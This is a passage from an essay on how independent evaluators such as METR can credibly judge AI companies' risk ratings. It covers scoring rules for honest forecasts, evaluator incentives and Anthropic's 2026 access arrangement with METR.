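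IUCN combines different kinds of evidence by placing a species in the most serious category that any one of its five criteria supports. It compares this to emergency doctors, who concentrate on a patient's worst symptom and don't average it with the good signs. An AI company could likewise refuse to let a low rate of routine misbehaviour offset a worrying result on weapons.

### Who should announce the fall

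Even a well-designed gauge needs someone to interpret unclear cases, and readers will ask what that person stands to gain. Suppose they think a risk is as likely to have fallen as not. A company that would save money on safeguards announces a fall 90 percent of the time when the risk has fallen and 60 percent when it hasn't. Its announcement should raise readers' confidence only from 50 to 60 percent, because 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. An evaluator whose reputation would suffer from a false all-clear is more careful, announcing a fall 70 percent of the time when there is one and 7 percent when there isn't. Its announcement should raise readers' confidence to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.07), or about 91 percent. The evaluator misses more real falls than the company does, but its announcements are much stronger evidence.

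An evaluator should be penalized for being too pessimistic as well as for being too optimistic. If only optimism were penalized, it would have the same motive as the Italian scientists who reportedly gave the top of their range after the L'Aquila convictions. One way to penalize both is to have the evaluator publish a probability, r, that the next quarter's panel will fail, and to score it afterwards. The penalty is (r − 1)² if the panel fails and r² if it passes. An evaluator that privately believes the chance is 10 percent expects a penalty of 0.09 if it says so. If it says 40 percent to be safe, the expected penalty doubles to 0.18, and if it says zero, the expected penalty is 0.10. Under this formula, an evaluator always minimizes its expected penalty by reporting what it believes. But the formula works only for events that happen often enough to score, so it can't keep an evaluator honest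 about the chance of a catastrophe.

Anthropic's agreement with METR provides some of what such an evaluator would need. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

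METR's November review shows why access matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August report expressed more confidence than the version METR read that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the company was to a doubling. With the same kind of access, METR could tell them whether a rating had come down by a wide margin or a narrow one.

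SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from the work if it had to meet the independence rules for financial auditors. The article came out a month before Anthropic announced the terms. The right to publish without a veto addresses part of the criticism, but not the personal ties.

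METR has a reason to be accurate, since its influence depends on its reputation. It is probably not short of money. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months, which should help it stay independent as long as the money doesn't come from the companies it evaluates. But if Anthropic can end the arrangement, METR might lose access the following year for refusing to endorse a lower rating, even if it was right to refuse. That pressure would be weaker if access were granted for a fixed term and the company had to explain publicly any decision to end it early.

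Giving evaluators access to a company's secrets also creates a risk, because thieves can target the evaluators too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

METR has so far mostly reviewed ratings that companies set themselves. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest it has come to setting a gauge of its own. Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independently of product launches, which would make it harder for a company to choose when good news appears. METR wrote the conclusions, but the companies approved which private information it could include, so they could have kept out an awkward detail.

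METR has already followed one practice that an AI gauge would need. When Anthropic revised part of its February report during METR's review, METR published its original and updated reviews together, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see which of METR's opinions had changed and why.
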